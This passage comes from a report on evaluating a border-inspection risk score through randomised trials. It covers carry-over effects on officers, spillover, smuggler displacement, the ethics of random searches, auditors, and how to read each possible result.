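In months 4 to 9, some ports have the score and others don't, so the analysts can compare them in the same season. They can also compare each port with its own earlier results, which matters because ports differ so much. The analysis has to adjust for the date, or a summer rise in smuggling would look like an effect of the score. Comparing only the first and last columns would repeat the weakness of the Sydney figures.

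If the agency wants its busiest ports to go first, it can draw lots among the busy ports and then among the others. The six pilot ports don't belong in the comparison, since the agency chose them rather than drawing lots. Silent scoring and random searches are as useful here as in the lane trial, and the agency should start them in the first three months.

A trial of better management should also compare ports, because management can't change from shift to shift. The agency could assign ports at random to four groups: no change, the score, better management, or both. Better management could mean the methods that worked for US Customs, such as a supervisor's review of each fruitless search, or it could mean performance contracts. According to the World Bank, 15 inspectors at Madagascar's main port signed such contracts in September 2016 for a six-month pilot, which customs later extended to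 several other offices. An agency planning a similar extension could choose the offices by lot.

### When officers learn from the score

Switching the score on and off by shift has a serious drawback, because officers remember what they learned from it. Suppose an invented group of officers find violators at these rates:

| Officer's experience of the score | Violations found per 10,000 travellers |
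|---|---|
| Has never had it | 1.0 |
| First shift with it | 1.6 |
| After six months with it | 1.3 |
| Loses it after six months | 0.7 |

After six months, the score adds 0.3 finds. But if officers have come to depend on it, they will do badly in shifts without it. The trial might then compare 1.3 finds with 0.7 and show a benefit of 0.6, twice the true figure. Carry-over can also hide a benefit. If officers had learned from the score what to look for, they might find 1.2 violators in shifts without it, and the trial would show a benefit of only 0.1.

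Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, name these differences. In the table, the global effect is 0.3, the sum of an immediate effect of 0.6 and a habituation effect of −0.3. The skilling effect, which compares officers who lose the score with officers who have never had it, is also −0.3. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes with use.

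One recommended design is a "stepped double wedge", in which some people have the algorithm throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different dates. This design removes the bias but gives less precise estimates, and violations are so rare that a border agency would hardly have enough of them to estimate all four effects.

As a compromise, the agency can assign most officers by lane and shift, but keep a few who always have the score and a few who never do. It can then compare how often officers refer travellers, which takes far fewer shifts than comparing finds. If officers working without the score for a day refer many fewer people than colleagues who have never had it, their earlier use of the score is probably still affecting their decisions. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that what one officer sees doesn't affect another's decisions. Officers who share a break room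 may well tell each other what the score flags, so those who never have it should work at a different port.

Madagascar's trial had a mild form of this problem. Chalendard and colleagues found signs that the risk unit's comments also improved on declarations the computer had not selected for detailed comments. Such spillover makes the measured effect smaller than the real one.

### Other ways the trial could mislead

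A border trial should run for at least six months and report each month's results separately, because a risk score can seem more effective than it is while it is still new, as in the Texas bail study.

Officers may also work harder when a flag leaves a record that a supervisor can check. Chalendard and colleagues included the group with monitoring but no extra information for this reason. A border agency can handle this more simply by recording decisions the same way in every lane and telling all officers that it does so.

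Lanes can affect each other through the secondary inspection bays. If officers with the score fill the bays, officers without it will release people for lack of space, and their misses will rise. Each group therefore needs its own share of the bays.

Many travellers cross the border repeatedly. Grimon and Mills kept each family in one group throughout their trial. They contrast this with a similar trial in another agency that randomised by team and day, so families with repeated reports became more likely to have a report handled with the score. At a border, a search in a lane with the score might deter a commuter from smuggling the next day in a lane without it. The agency could assign the score by number plate instead, but then every officer would see it for some cars and not for others, which would make carry-over worse.

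Smugglers can't easily avoid the score if the lanes that use it change at random every shift and nobody outside the port knows which ones they are. In a staged roll-out, they can drive to a port without it. If they do, finds would fall at ports with the score and rise at those without it, and the subtraction would make it look as if the score had increased misses, even if it hadn't. Searching vehicles at random at both kinds of port and checking whether traffic has moved would help to expose this.

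A full search may also miss well-hidden goods. If inspectors miss the same share in both groups, the trial understates the difference in finds but still shows which group had more. It can favour the wrong group if the score leads officers to better-hidden goods, because inspectors will record some of those referrals as false positives. A second team could repeat a random sample of the searches that found nothing, and covert testers could check the secondary inspectors too.

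Finally, the assignment can fail. The Colorado trial had a coding error that made some families' assignment depend on the number of siblings, and the researchers had to adjust for it. The stored scores make such faults easier to detect, since travellers in the two sets of lanes should have nearly the same average score.

### Searching people nobody suspects

At the invented port, 1,999 of every 2,000 random searches of released travellers would find nothing. Each of those travellers would lose time, and some would feel humiliated or accused. The agency can't ask for consent, because smugglers would refuse. It can limit the searches to vehicles and bags, set a maximum delay, tell people that a computer picked them at random, and have an outside ethics committee approve the number of searches.

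That number need not be huge. A random sample of 20,000 travellers released by officers without the score would contain about 10 violators. The confidence interval would run from about 5 to 18, which would mean that officers intercept between 10% and 30% of violations. Even this rough estimate would show how much a score could improve on officers' decisions. At an assumed $60 an hour, the searches would cost about $400,000, far less than the $15.3 million Canada spent developing its indicator. Searching 1.41 million people would cost about $28 million.

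An untested score can also harm innocent people. Canada has 82 million travellers a year, so if a score raised officers' referral rate by just a tenth of a percentage point, they would send another 82,000 people to secondary inspection annually. Withholding the score from some lanes is less objectionable, since officers there would keep working as they do now.

### Secrecy and independent auditors

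An agency may object that publishing the trial would tell smugglers how likely they are to get caught. That is a fair reason to withhold the interception rate, but the agency could still publish the relative change in finds and false positives without revealing either group's rate. It should also keep the lane assignments secret until the trial ends.

Auditors with security clearance can see what is withheld from the public. GAO wrote two versions of its 2019 review of American land ports, a restricted one in June and a public one in August. The public version leaves out the secret figures but still criticises the agency's targets and testing. In a trial, the auditor should receive the analysis plan before the first shift and the individual records afterwards. An auditor who gets only the agency's summary can't check whether the agency left out a port with unfavourable results.

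Chalendard and colleagues accept that customs risk analysis has to be secret, but they ran a randomised trial of it and published the results. They say building the necessary trust took four years of close work between the World Bank and Madagascar's customs service.

### What each result would justify

Before the trial starts, the agency should decide how large a loss of finds it would accept and how many needless referrals one extra find is worth. It can then read the results as follows:

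| Result | Conclusion it would justify |
|---|---|
| Fewer false positives, and the trial rules out a serious loss of finds | Adopt the score, and continue random inspections to check that the benefit lasts. |
| Fewer false positives, but also fewer finds | The score may only have made officers refer fewer people. Compare it with officers alone at the same lower number of referrals. |
| More finds from the same number of referrals | Adopt the score. The agency can keep the extra finds or use the gain to refer fewer people. |
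| More finds, but more false positives | Adopt the score only if the extra finds are worth the extra searches at the agreed rate, and officers alone could not do as well by referring more people. |
| No improvement, although the stored scores rank travellers well | Officers are not using a good score well. Change the screen, the training or the supervision, and test again. |
| No improvement, and the stored scores rank travellers badly | Rebuild the score or drop it. |
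| The score alone does better than officers with the score | Officers' overrides are doing harm on balance. Restrict them or ask for better reasons, while keeping whatever human review the law requires. |
| Better management of officers does as well as the score | Improve management first. Pay for the score only if the two together do better than management alone. |
| An early gain disappears within months | Do not adopt the score on the strength of the early results. |
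| More undeclared purchases found, but fewer weapons | Do not adopt the score as a security measure. It may still be worth having for collecting duty. |
| The confidence interval includes both a useful gain and a serious loss | The trial was too small. Extend it or add ports before deciding. |
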